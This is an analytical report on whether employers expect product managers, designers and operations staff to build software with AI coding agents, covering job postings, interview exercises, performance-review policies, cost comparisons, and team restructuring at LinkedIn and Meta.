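Mentions of AI vary widely among operations jobs. AI terms appear in only 2.3% of business operations postings, but in 20.3% of those for sales operations. When employers mention AI in postings for operations or finance staff, they sometimes want something closer to building than they ask of product managers. Corvi's examples include automating reporting cycles and using Claude or ChatGPT to "build automated workflows" for financial reports. An employee might do this with a coding agent, or might need only a chatbot and good instructions. Corvi chose the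 examples to illustrate the range of tasks, so they don't show how common such postings are. The business blog Rework, however, argues that for non-technical jobs in general, employers want people who can direct AI and check its work, not people who build with it.

The type of employer matters as well as the job. In InterviewStack's larger analysis, generative AI skills appeared in 36% of product manager postings at companies that sell software by subscription, compared with 13% in financial technology and 12% in both healthcare and consulting. One exception is the bank Morgan Stanley, which mentioned AI in 25 of its 37 product manager postings. Seniority made less difference, with generative AI appearing in 15.4% of entry-level postings and 16.1% of senior ones.

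Demand is also concentrated in a few companies. According to Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*, 95% of employers had no AI postings, and 1% of companies accounted for 90% of AI postings. These figures predate the recent highs in AI mentions, so demand may be less concentrated now.

This unevenness explains why surveys of job postings can reach such different conclusions. KDnuggets' *The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now* cites an analysis by the technology job site Dice, in which the share of US tech postings requiring AI skills rose from 15% in January 2024 to 75% by mid-2026. Perry's *The Rise of AI in Job Postings* uses data from Ashby, which makes hiring software. Among jobs filled in 2026, more than half of technical job descriptions and about a third of business ones mentioned AI. Small companies mentioned it more often than large ones, which Perry suggests may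 be because so many new start-ups work on AI. People looking for jobs at start-ups will therefore get a very different impression from those looking at hospitals.

An employer that wants more software built with AI can hire specialists instead of requiring everyone to build it. Stripe, a payments company, advertised for a "Forward Deployed AI Accelerator" to work inside its marketing team and make AI the normal way of working, according to The Next Web's *The seven new job titles that AI created*. A marketing team with such a specialist might build more software without asking more of its other members, although Stripe wants the whole team to use AI. The same article reports that "vibe coder" has become a job title, and LinkedIn and Meta have also created builder jobs.

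### What happens in interviews

Interviews for product managers require candidates to build something with AI more often than job advertisements suggest, but still mostly at technology companies and for jobs on AI products. Meta's interview is the best documented. Candidates first spend about 30 minutes on a traditional "product sense" question, in which they propose a product and defend their decisions. They then vibe code a prototype of it, according to Northeastern University's *AI Product Manager Interview Questions (2026 Guide)* (2026).

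One candidate took this interview in January 2026 for a job on Meta's AI track, and described it in Exponent's *L5 Product Manager, AI track Interview Experience*. A recruiter said that the process had changed only the week before. The candidate made a volunteering app with a tool based on Meta's Llama model. The interviewer then asked how much text the model would have to process, how quickly it would respond, how it would find the information it needed and how much computing power it would use. The candidate was unprepared for these questions and didn't reach the final round, so being able to make a prototype was evidently not enough.

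Meta hadn't yet standardised the exercise. In another candidate's interview, most of the questions were about retrieving information and making product decisions. A product manager at Meta told the rejected candidate that interviewers were basically judging how people wrote prompts. That may be sensible, since better prompts correlated with better apps in the Zurich experiment.

Not every applicant to Meta has to do the exercise. It seems to be mainly for product managers applying for senior or AI-focused jobs, according to Prepfully's *How serious Product Manager candidates prepare for Meta interviews*. The rejected candidate was applying for a less senior job, so this isn't a strict rule. Apple runs a separate, more technical set of interviews for AI product managers, but Northeastern University's description of them doesn't mention a building exercise.

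Reports from other companies are less detailed. Gupta (2026), in *Vibe Coding Interviews for PMs*, traces the spread of the exercise partly through anonymous online posts and admits that there is "shockingly little good, verified information". The first report came from Google in July 2025, though others disputed it. Reports from Meta and Adobe followed in February 2026, and from Microsoft in March and May.

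Gupta, who coaches product managers, also asked students where they had encountered the exercise. They named Figma, Shopify, v0, Perplexity and NBCUniversal in the United States, Paytm, Flipkart and Zomato in India, and Airwallex, Bolt and Kraken in Europe. Their reports are better evidence than anonymous posts, but people who pay for coaching on AI product management probably apply for AI jobs more often than other product managers.

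The coaching company IGotAnOffer also says that candidate reports are scarce. In the few it has seen, Microsoft and Google's Indian operation gave the exercise only to AI product managers, and Adobe included it in take-home work. Gupta, IGotAnOffer, Exponent and Prepfully all make money by preparing people for interviews, so they have a commercial reason to draw attention to a new kind of test, but none of them suggests that most product managers have to take it.

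Gupta's newsletter, Product Growth, describes three forms of the exercise: a 45-minute task to build a version of a given feature, a product design question that ends with a prototype, and homework whose instructions mention a prototype. These test somewhat different skills, because a candidate with a week at home can ask for help or start again, while one with half an hour has to notice quickly that something has gone wrong.

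Interviewers often care more about judgement than about the prototype. According to Pelaez's (2026) guide to Meta's exercise, it tests whether candidates keep control of the product's direction while they work with AI. Jyothi Nookula, a product leader at DataRobot whom Gupta quotes, says interviewers watch whether candidates accept the AI's first suggestion or look for unusual cases it might have missed. Jiaona Zhang, the chief product officer at Laurel, asks candidates to share their screens because experience with AI is easier to claim than to demonstrate.

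Jaclyn Konzelmann, a product director at Google, would worry about a candidate who started vibe coding immediately, because knowing what to build matters so much. A product manager could therefore fail an interview by building too little or too soon, depending on the interviewer. These accounts cover only product managers, and don't show that employers set similar exercises for people in marketing or operations.

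### What counts in performance reviews

Performance reviews affect many more non-engineers than interview exercises do, but review policies mostly cover AI use in general rather than vibe coding. In an early case, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told all staff in an April 2025 memo that using AI well was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it.

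Meta followed in November 2025, when its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation from 2026, as HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) reports. The policy covers all roles and affects promotions and raises, according to People Matters. Employees must show how AI has increased their output, sped up their work or improved their results. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) describes the policy as fully active by February 2026.

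Under Meta's 2026 review system, around 3% of employees may be rated as not meeting expectations and get no bonus, according to Fortune (2026). AI is only one part of the rating, though, so someone who delivers good results by other means might still do well.

Consulting firms have adopted similar policies for staff who mostly aren't programmers:

- KPMG assesses all its staff, including the most junior, on how well they have met the firm's AI objectives, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*. The firm already tracks their use of tools such as Microsoft's Copilot.
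- Accenture considers AI use when it promotes people to senior positions, and has started tracking how often some senior staff log in to its AI tools each week, according to TechRepublic's *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption* (2026).

Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, has presented AI adoption as a condition of promotion, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things*. But the company exempts staff in 12 European countries, on US federal contracts and in some joint ventures, according to Fortune (2026).

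Google reportedly includes AI use in performance reviews across all departments, and some of its teams have written it into their role descriptions. The source, The AI Report's *Google Integrates AI Usage into Employee Performance Reviews Across All Departments*, is a second-hand summary, so the details are less certain. The approved tools it lists include an AI avatar that sales staff can use to rehearse their pitches. A salesperson could presumably use that often and score well without making any software.

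None of these policies explicitly requires non-engineers to build software. Log-ins are a particularly poor measure of building, because a person can open a tool every week and do very little with it, while a colleague who builds one useful report generator may not need to open the AI tool again for a month. Results, which Meta emphasizes, are a better measure. An operations employee who automates a weekly task can point to the hours saved, so building may be a good way to meet Meta's requirement, though not the only one.

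### What colleagues expect without writing it down

At Netflix, vibe coding is more common in daily work than in formal hiring requirements. Many of its product manager postings don't list AI fluency, and IGotAnOffer found no candidate reports of a vibe coding interview there. But a former lead product manager at Netflix, who now coaches candidates, told IGotAnOffer that many people at the company vibe code heavily in their daily work. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, has encouraged "an aspiration for AI fluency" among employees and candidates.

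The same gap is larger among designers. Half of the designers in a Designer Fund survey cited by InterviewStack had released AI-generated code in production software, but InterviewStack's own analysis found AI-assisted development in only 1.1% of product designer postings. Employers may consider the skill too ordinary to list, as InterviewStack suggests, or they may not have updated their job descriptions. The survey also probably attracted designers who were especially interested in AI, and it would count someone who had released one small change the same as someone who released code every day. However, 65% of designers in the survey said they were taking on more product or engineering work, which suggests that the change goes beyond occasional experiments.

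The figures that people often quote for product managers measure general AI use, not whether employers require vibe coding. InterviewStack cites a 2025 survey by Productboard, a company that sells software to product managers, in which 94% of 379 product professionals used AI every day. They mentioned saving time on specifications, research and messages to colleagues, all of which they could do with a chatbot. The respondents were Productboard's own users, who are probably keener on AI than most. The survey is good evidence that these product managers use AI, but weak evidence that they build with it or that anyone expects them to.

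Some people who train product managers already treat vibe coding as part of the job. Carnegie Mellon University teaches it to product management students (Ott, 2026, *How AI and Vibe Coding Transform Product Management*). Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, has published an article on why product managers need it. Graduates who learn to bring a prototype to a discussion may lead their colleagues to see this as normal, even if no employer requires it.

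This expectation can't be general yet. Even among people with organisational OpenAI accounts, most weren't using Codex in June 2026. Workers outside the technology industry are further behind. Hiring Lab found that only about 43% of US workers regularly used AI at work in 2025, and managers are likely to start by asking many of the others to try a chatbot.

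## When does it pay to build it yourself instead of asking an engineer?

Product managers and operations teams usually benefit from building software with a coding agent when they need a prototype or a small internal tool and no engineer can start on it soon. Building it themselves avoids the handoff and the wait. But it also takes hours they would otherwise spend talking to customers and choosing which problem to solve, and any software that stays in use needs upkeep.

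### What the builder saves and spends

Explaining a request to an engineer, waiting for the result and correcting it can take far longer than the programming. At the ride-hailing company Uber, "two hours of prototyping unblocked four weeks of discussion", according to the blog Elezea's 2026 review of writing on product management. People probably repeat that example because it is striking, but it is believable that a team would spend four weeks discussing a product it can't see yet.

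Less of the idea also gets lost when a product manager builds the prototype, because they see any misunderstanding on the screen and correct it within minutes. But more can get lost when they hand the prototype to an engineer. The prototype shows what the software should do but not why, and the engineer can't tell which details the product manager chose and which the agent made up. Elezea concludes from Uber's experience that teams still need a written document to record the reasons.

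Brodzinski (2026) explains in *When an AI Prototype Turns into a Product* how AI-written specifications can make this worse. Product managers used to write short specifications because long ones were tedious, and engineers asked about whatever was unclear. An agent can now write a detailed four-page specification in a moment. After several good ones, the product manager may stop checking them. The engineers may notice this, stop reading the specifications, and pass them straight to their own agents. The product manager and engineers then no longer have the conversations that used to catch mistakes.

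The main drawback of building it yourself is the time it takes. Malte Scholz, quoted in *To vibe code or not to vibe code* (Berger Cabral, 2026), thinks people choose work that makes them feel productive and avoid "the uncomfortable thinking work". He says they enjoy adjusting code but may not have thought hard about the problem it is meant to solve. The software company Atlassian reports that when one of its product managers turns into an engineer, the team loses touch with its customers and stops discussing strategy.

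Engineers have coding agents too, so an engineer's help also takes less work than it used to. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research on programmers up to the end of 2024, in which AI made only the experienced ones more productive. That result may not apply to non-engineers using today's agents, which do much more of the work by themselves. Still, a fair comparison is between a non-engineer with an agent and an engineer who has the same agent and can also read the code.

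### Ten ideas, one of which survives

Suppose a product manager has ten feature ideas, and customers will turn out to want one of them. The figures here are assumed for illustration. An hour of the product manager's time costs the company $80, and an hour of an engineer's costs $100. For each prototype an engineer makes, the product manager spends three hours explaining and answering questions, and the engineer spends four hours building with an agent. Without an engineer, the product manager needs six hours to make each one. Either way, the product manager then spends four hours showing the prototype to customers.

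| For all ten ideas | An engineer builds | The product manager builds |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager's time | 70 hours | 100 hours |
| Engineer's time | 40 hours | none |
| Cost | $9,600 | $8,000 |

Building saves only $1,600, and the saving disappears if a prototype takes the product manager eight hours instead of six. An inexperienced builder who gets stuck could easily lose two hours.

The larger gain comes from trying more ideas. If a team has ten ideas, only one of them is good, and nobody knows which, engineers who can spare only 12 hours this quarter can prototype three and have a 30% chance of finding it. A product manager who builds all ten will find it, as long as the customer tests are reliable. If the good idea is worth $50,000, building all ten adds $35,000 to the expected gain and costs about $5,000 more than having an engineer build three.

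The product manager also spends 30 more hours than if an engineer built all ten ideas. That is enough time for 15 customer conversations at two hours each, including preparation. If those conversations ruled out four ideas before anyone built them, they would save 40 hours of building and testing, so talking to customers first can be the faster way to get through the list.

A rougher prototype may also be enough. Product management trainer Marty Cagan said in a talk that good teams were making 30 to 50 prototypes a week long before AI, according to Enterpret, which sells software for analysing customer feedback. At six hours each, even 30 would take 180 hours, so most must have been much quicker to make. If a drawing of a screen is enough to show that customers aren't interested, working software adds nothing. Working software is more useful when the idea depends on how the software behaves,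 as with a search that has to handle misspelled names.

If one idea in ten is worth keeping, engineers still have to turn it into production software. The product manager can delete the other nine prototypes, so nobody has to maintain them.

### An operations team's tool, including upkeep

An internal tool costs money for as long as people use it. Suppose an operations team spends four hours a week copying delivery dates from suppliers' emails into a spreadsheet, and a small tool could do this instead. If an hour of the team's time costs $40, the tool would save $640 in a four-week month.

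A team member who builds the tool with an agent spends 30 hours on it, which costs $1,200. Upkeep takes four hours of that person's time each month, because suppliers change the layout of their emails, and one hour of an engineer's time for problems the builder can't solve, for a total of $260. If an engineer builds the tool, the team spends five hours explaining it and the engineer spends 14 hours on it, for a total of $1,600. Upkeep then takes only an hour and a half of an engineer's time a month, or $150, but the engineer can't deliver the tool for four months. These figures are also assumptions, and they leave out the cost of the AI tools and of any serious mistake.

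| | The team builds | An engineer builds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Months before anyone can use it | 0 | 4 |
| Upkeep per month | $260 | $150 |
| Net gain after one year | $3,360 | $2,320 |
| Net gain after three years | $12,480 | $14,080 |

The team's own tool is ahead at first because it starts saving time immediately. The engineer's version overtakes it during the 22nd month because it costs less to maintain. The team could also use its own tool until the engineer is free to replace it. This gives the best result over three years, $14,400, and the team finds out whether the tool is useful before an engineer spends time on it. If the request is too small ever to reach the top of an engineer's list, the alternative is to keep copying dates by hand, and building the tool looks much better.

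Upkeep can also cost more than a tool saves. Upkeep on this one costs $260 a month, so it has to save the team at least six and a half hours a month, or about an hour and a half a week. A tool that saved less than that would lose money every month, even if it had cost nothing to build. Coding agents make such tools tempting to build, because people notice the afternoon it takes to make one but not the hours of upkeep it will need later. Better agents should reduce the cost of upkeep, but someone still has to notice when a supplier changes its emails.

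### What product teams said about it

Hour-long interviews that Li and colleagues held in May and June 2025 support some of these assumptions. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, Discord and mailing lists, and chose 22 people from 50 replies. The participants came from universities and companies of different sizes. Nine were designers, four were software engineers, four were founders or people who both designed and programmed, three researched how people use products, and only two were product managers. All of them had already used a vibe coding tool for professional work or a substantial side project, so the study missed people who had never wanted to try.

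The interviewees' work went through four stages:

1. They prepared the idea before asking for any code, by sketching it, collecting screenshots and breaking it into parts. One founder explained that a request for a glass of water was too vague. It was better to specify the water, the amount and the shape of the glass, and then ask the tool to put them together.
2. They had the tool generate the software in small steps, and went back a step when one failed. Large requests made it more likely to forget part of what they had asked for.
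3. They debugged and edited the result by hand. Someone who understood the code often had to do this.
4. They tested whether the software behaved correctly as well as whether it looked right. Problems sent them back to an earlier stage.

The people interviewed valued speed most. They could go straight to a working prototype instead of drawing every screen in detail, and designers no longer had to wait for someone to program their ideas. An engineer said passing work between roles and revising it now took a few days instead of weeks. A designer found it easier to win engineers' support with a working prototype. The product managers could test ideas sooner and explain them better, but they found it hard to judge whether the result was correct and depended on others to check it.

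Some of the saved time went into more building. One product manager said it was easy to spend a whole day on small changes and still be unhappy with the result. A founder was given more projects because the work had become faster. A designer warned that people might settle for a decent first version and skip the difficult exploration that leads to better ideas.

Li and colleagues distinguish "intending the right design", where the team knows what it wants and tries to get the software to match, from "designing the right intention", where the team asks whether it wants the right thing. In the customer feedback dashboard, separating praise from complaints improves the design. The team questions the intention when it asks whether the company should count complaints at all, or instead telephone the customers who left. Working on the design with an agent brings quick, visible rewards, and Li and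 colleagues worry that this speed leaves too little time to question the intention.

We can't tell from the interviews how often this happens, because nobody measured how the teams spent their time or whether their products got better. The tools have also improved greatly since mid-2025, so complaints about broken database connections and forgotten instructions probably apply less to the agents of late 2026. Less debugging would bring the four stages closer to three and make building take less work. But it wouldn't help a team notice that it had chosen the wrong problem, and it might let the team go further before finding out.

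### Why faster coding need not mean faster products

Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of the time needed to make a product, and AI makes it *k* times as fast. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *s*, while coding now takes *s*/*k*. The new total, as a share of the old one, is therefore

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a feature takes ten weeks, three of them for coding, then *s* is 0.3. Making coding five times as fast gives 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76, so the feature takes 7.6 weeks. Even instant coding would only bring it down to seven. After the fivefold speedup, cutting one week of discussion would save more time than eliminating the remaining 0.6 weeks of coding.

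A product manager who builds can also shorten the other seven weeks. If two of those weeks were spent waiting for an engineer to make a prototype, a product manager who makes it instead removes most of that wait, which faster engineers alone might not do. But if the hours spent building make the product manager's customer research take a week longer, half the gain is lost.

The effect appears in real software projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of when they started using AI tools. It compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, to limit how many people in the comparison group were already using AI privately. The table gives the estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents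 that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to a project's history, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Level after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and this human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

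A simplified version of their model shows how little extra code can help. Let *a* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort that follows, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *a* rises to 2.8 while *h* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%, so in this version of the model developers are already near the ceiling, and only more or faster human work can raise that ceiling. The full model has several stages, and agents can do part of the later ones, so the ceiling may be higher in practice.

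Some of the gap may come from how Demirer and colleagues measured output. AI tends to write longer code, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much useful work. And a team that releases once a month may put more into each release, which a count of releases wouldn't reflect.

Their figures from four software marketplaces avoid some of this problem. The number of new apps had grown quickly since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play, and little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or numbers of ratings, did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. They may have been worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

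The study covers developers rather than non-engineers, and it leaves out software that companies make only for themselves. That exclusion matters for the delivery-date tool, because a team is already waiting to use it and there is no need to attract users in an app store. An internal tool can save time from its first day. Faster coding is likely to help much less when a product manager hopes to reach new customers.

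### When deciding becomes the bottleneck

If building no longer holds a team up, many product leaders think the next bottleneck will be deciding what to build. According to Elezea, Mike Krieger of Anthropic has said this is now the bottleneck for the team behind Claude Code, where AI writes 90–95% of the code. Scholz also expects product management to hold teams up.

This happened at the fitness company Whoop, where Hilary Gridley led the product team when AI tools became good enough for product managers to build ideas they had been saving up. In *Drowning in Demos?*, Gridley describes how they went on a "prototyping binge" and the company's way of making decisions couldn't keep up. In the example with ten ideas, somebody similarly has to compare ten working prototypes that all look plausible, each from a product manager who has just spent a day on it.

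Surveys are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Elezea cites a spring 2026 survey of 309 senior product leaders, in which about 88% had adopted coding assistants but only 36% thought AI had strengthened how their organisation worked. In Atlassian's *State of Teams 2026*, 89% of executives said AI had made work faster, but only 6% were confident they could point to a financial return across the organisation. Slow decisions could explain these gaps, but so could poor software, weak sales or the difficulty of measuring a return.

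Demirer and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because their data begin when a developer writes code, after somebody has decided what to build, and the delays they identify come later, in review and release. According to Elezea, the writer John Cutler calls the idea that the bottleneck has moved to product management a lazy metaphor, and prefers to ask how quickly the whole organisation learns. That seems right for many teams, since a bank may wait mainly for its legal department and a start-up for its first customers.

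Coding agents also can't remove the time it takes to find out whether people want something. Leah Tharin, who used to work at the document-tools company Smallpdf, said experiments there took weeks to give a real answer, even with 50 million users. Cat Wu of Anthropic takes the opposite view and treats releasing a product as the test, because AI models improve so fast that a plan can be out of date before the project ends. This can work if customers tolerate frequent changes and the company can undo its mistakes, so it would be a poor way to test payroll software.

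AI can also speed up some of the learning. One product team at Atlassian replaced a two-week research cycle with an agent that combined support requests, survey comments and usage data, and got similar insights in an afternoon. Atlassian says a team can now go from an idea to a prototype, customers' reactions and a decision within a week. Atlassian sells software to such teams, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but its example suggests that a product manager may gain more from an agent that studies customers than from one that builds features.

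### Should every product manager build?

Vivek Sunkara, a product manager at the bank Citi, argued in Communications of the ACM that vibe coding is a "competitive necessity" for product managers who work with AI. It lets them build prototypes in days instead of weeks, and lets people without technical training contribute directly. Fowler cites a saying from the design firm IDEO that a prototype is worth a thousand meetings. In *Vibe Coding is for PMs* (2025), the analyst firm RedMonk expected the greatest benefit to come from product managers working more closely with developers.

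Building can also teach product managers how software works. Teresa Torres, a coach whom Berger Cabral quotes, made things with AI models and learned where the models get stuck. Atlassian finds that product managers who contribute even small pieces of code ask better questions and notice problems earlier. They can learn this way even if nobody uses what they build. That is a good reason to learn vibe coding, though a few projects may provide most of the benefit.

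But Sunkara also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI can raise productivity by 40% but shorten the time to market by only 5%. By the formula for total time, this would happen if the 40% gain applied to work that took a little over a sixth of the schedule. A team can build a prototype in days instead of weeks and still release the product on almost the same date.

Chris Butler, director of product operations for a team at GitHub, accepts the case for early prototypes. His team uses feedback from meetings to make "straw man" prototypes for colleagues to react to, according to O'Reilly's *Chris Butler on GenAI in Product Management*. But in Berger Cabral's article, Butler objects to managers expecting a product manager to vibe code something that then goes into production and grows to a million users. He also says this expectation is the biggest reason every vibe-coded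 start-up fails, which goes well beyond the evidence. The people Li and colleagues interviewed also distinguished early prototypes from production software. The arithmetic of the ten ideas supports this distinction, because most of the benefit comes from being able to throw nine of them away.

Cagan thinks product managers should "build to learn", which means making prototypes to find out what is worth making. He separates this from "build to earn", which means making a product the business can sell and support. Cagan (2026), in *AI and the Future of the Product Role*, adds that a prototype has to be tested with customers to see whether it is valuable and easy to use, with other departments to see whether it suits the business, and with engineers to see whether they can build it properly. Making a prototype is less work than testing it, so a product manager who shows it to nobody has left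 most of the work undone.

Whether a product manager's prototype helps depends on the company. In what Cagan calls the project model, managers have already chosen the features and the product manager coordinates their delivery, so a prototype can influence few decisions. In the product model, leaders give a team a problem and judge the team by the outcome, so prototypes can change what it does. The Silicon Valley Product Group, Cagan's training firm, wrote in July 2026 about teams that deliver faster with AI without getting better outcomes. Demirer and colleagues' finding that use of new apps stayed flat is consistent with this, although Cagan's firm makes money teaching the product model and he would probably recommend it anyway.

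Brodzinski is the most sceptical about turning the results into products. Brodzinski (2026), in *You (Still) Can’t Vibe-Code a Product*, followed up three start-ups that had built their products with Lovable, a vibe coding platform, and had reported impressive sales:

- Quicktables reported sales at a rate of €90,000 a year after two months. Its owners later sold it without any celebration.
- Lumoo reported a rate of €700,000 after nine months and aimed for €1 million by the end of 2025, but Brodzinski found no announcement that it had got there.
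- Plinq reported a rate of $450,000 after three months. A later report gave its sales over six months as roughly $100,000, less than half that rate.

Lumoo and Plinq also raised money from investors, but Lovable's chief executive, who benefits from such success stories, was a prominent investor in both. Brodzinski is right that we can learn little about a business by multiplying a few good weeks up to a year. But three cases can't show that nobody can vibe code a lasting product, and silence about a sales target is weak evidence of failure. Most start-ups fail however they write their software, so we would need to know whether vibe-coded ones fail more often.

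He says he has also erred by being too pessimistic. When his company began a project that relied heavily on AI, he expected fast progress at first and then a sharp slowdown as the code became harder to maintain, but the slowdown didn't come. This is a reason not to assume that AI-written code always becomes unmanageable, though the project had professional developers, so it doesn't show that a non-engineer's software would last as well.

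Brodzinski distinguishes a prototype from a product by asking whether people can throw it away without consequences. An operations team can apply this test to its own tools without knowing anything about code. If nobody would mind losing the delivery-date tool, the team can go on experimenting. If deleting it would leave warehouse staff not knowing what arrives tomorrow, the team has taken on a commitment and should have someone in mind to maintain the tool when its builder is on holiday.

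## How are companies changing the size and make-up of product teams?

Some technology companies are making product teams smaller and asking each member to do more kinds of work. LinkedIn now trains people to combine product management, design and programming in one job. Meta has regrouped part of its staff into teams of three to five people, and in early 2026 it considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%. It dropped the second half of that plan in May. Its own figures suggest AI had not made its teams nearly productive enough to justify such cuts.

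### LinkedIn's product builders

LinkedIn used to train beginners as associate product managers. Tomer Cohen, then its chief product officer, replaced that programme with one that teaches associate product builders coding, design and product management together, according to *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"* in Lenny's Newsletter. LinkedIn's job advertisement, *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, describes the full-time, two-year post as "a blend between Product Manager, Designer and Engineer".

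Cohen also created a job title, "full stack builder", that existing staff from any function can move into, as he explained on Lenny's Podcast (2025). Programmers call someone "full stack" if they work on both the screens people see and the systems behind them. Cohen extended the term to cover everything from the first idea to the launch. The title has its own career ladder, with standards for promotion to each level. The ladder probably matters more than the title, because a designer who spends half the week coding gains little if the company still judges designers only on their designs.

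Cohen complained that organisational bloat had stretched the time to build a feature to six months. He responded by putting builders into small groups, or pods, and giving them agents made for particular jobs. Some agents analyse data or make prototypes, while others criticise a product idea or look for its vulnerabilities. Cohen found that ready-made AI tools never worked on a large company's code without customisation, so LinkedIn had to adapt them first. A company that wants to copy the pods therefore needs engineers to adapt its tools, and those engineers may not be in the pods.

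Top performers at LinkedIn took up the tools fastest, although many people expect AI to help weaker colleagues catch up. To encourage adoption, LinkedIn made access to the tools exclusive. It also changed its performance reviews.

By late 2025, after four or five months of dedicated work, pods were running in several teams. They reported saving hours each week and making better product decisions. These reports are encouraging, but they come from enthusiastic people judging their own work, and saving hours doesn't necessarily mean finishing features sooner. Cohen had set out to fix the six-month cycle, so its length before and after the pods started would be much better evidence.

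Cohen has since left LinkedIn, after 14 years there and six as chief product officer, but still promotes the idea. Supra Insider's *The rise of the full stack builder* presents his version as a mindset and a rethinking of how people make products, "not as a job title". This is surprising because Cohen introduced the title, but the mindset and the title are compatible. Although an employer can't base promotions or pay on a mindset, it can encourage designers to code without changing their titles.

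Cohen has also acknowledged that collaboration is an unsolved problem. At a 2026 conference run by Miro, which makes software for group work, he spoke about what builders mean for roles, organisation charts and coordination. Miro's *The full-stack builder and the new shape of the product organization* describes collaboration as a challenge that "nobody has cracked yet". Miro has a commercial interest in stressing the problem because it sells products to address it. But the difficulty is real, because people who can each take an idea to launch alone may release products that don't fit together.

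### Meta's pods

Meta began with a small trial in 2025. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, set up five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer, according to Arise TV's *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. The pods were to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of planning six months ahead. Archibong compared this to a fast break in basketball, which lets a team take more shots.

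By October 2025, an internal document called the AI-Native Playbook was encouraging other teams to follow. Under the playbook, pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists, layers of middle management would disappear, and engineers, designers and product managers would all be called "builders", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

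The best-known pilot was in Reality Labs, Meta's headset and smart glasses division, in early 2026. About 1,000 people who worked on developer tools got one of three new titles: AI Builder, AI Pod Lead or AI Org Lead. The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* reports that the pods mixed people from different functions and that an engineer might take on design work. Meta hoped for a major jump in productivity and quality.

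By June 2026, at least 11 Meta units had adopted some form of pod. Each unit head was to oversee 30 to 50 people, while pod leads ran the daily work without formal authority. TechSpot reports that one pod lead complained of getting neither manager training nor access to the tools for rating staff. The complaint suggests a practical weakness in the design, because pod leads see the work every day but have no formal say in the ratings, while a unit head would need ten hours a week to give each of 40 people half an hour every two weeks.

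### Project OT

The pods were part of a far more ambitious plan called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior staff drew up in January 2026. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise it. Katie Paul of Reuters uncovered the plan through internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, and described it that August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

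Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that two interviewees said Meta executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta confirmed the figure but said it applied to scenarios for certain teams, not to the whole company. According to the same source, the exercise excluded several major units, and the scenarios always included moving people to other work instead of laying them off. One human-resources executive projected company-wide cuts at least as large as those three years earlier, when Meta shed about 25% of its staff.

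Meta planned two waves of layoffs, in May and November. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. The next day, in the first wave, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. In the same week it moved about 7,000 others into AI work, and it gave up plans to fill 6,000 open positions.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. By then, any of three developments could have been enough: employees were in open revolt, some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending, and internal data suggested that agents were falling short of expectations.

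Teams remained smaller even after Meta cancelled the November wave. The layoffs and transfers took some 15,000 people out of their previous jobs, nearly a fifth of the company. Headcount in some engineering units fell by as much as 30% by the end of May. Gergely Orosz writes in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that some teams lost 30–40% of their people and struggled with the work that remained. Some had lost engineers who knew things about their systems that nobody else did.

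### How deep a cut could the productivity gains support?

In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, posted figures that allow a rough check on the plan. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%.

If the same number of people make 1.36 times as many features as before, the company needs only 74% of them (1/1.36) to make the old number, so it can cut 26%. To keep output the same after a 60% cut, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much. If a pod of four replaces a team of 15, each person has to produce 3.75 times as much.

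Code changes had reached 3.2 times their old level, which by the same arithmetic would allow a cut of 69%. If executives had judged by code alone, they would have considered the 60% scenarios cautious. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between commits and releases among GitHub developers.

This calculation is crude, because some features are much bigger than others and AI may not have caused the whole increase. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported a headcount only 1% lower than a year before, including people who were about to leave, so "the same number of people" is roughly right for the company as a whole. But the May transfers took thousands of people away from product work, and the productivity of those who remained may have risen by more than 36%. Even so, Meta would have to be very wrong about its own output for the true figure to be 2.5 times.

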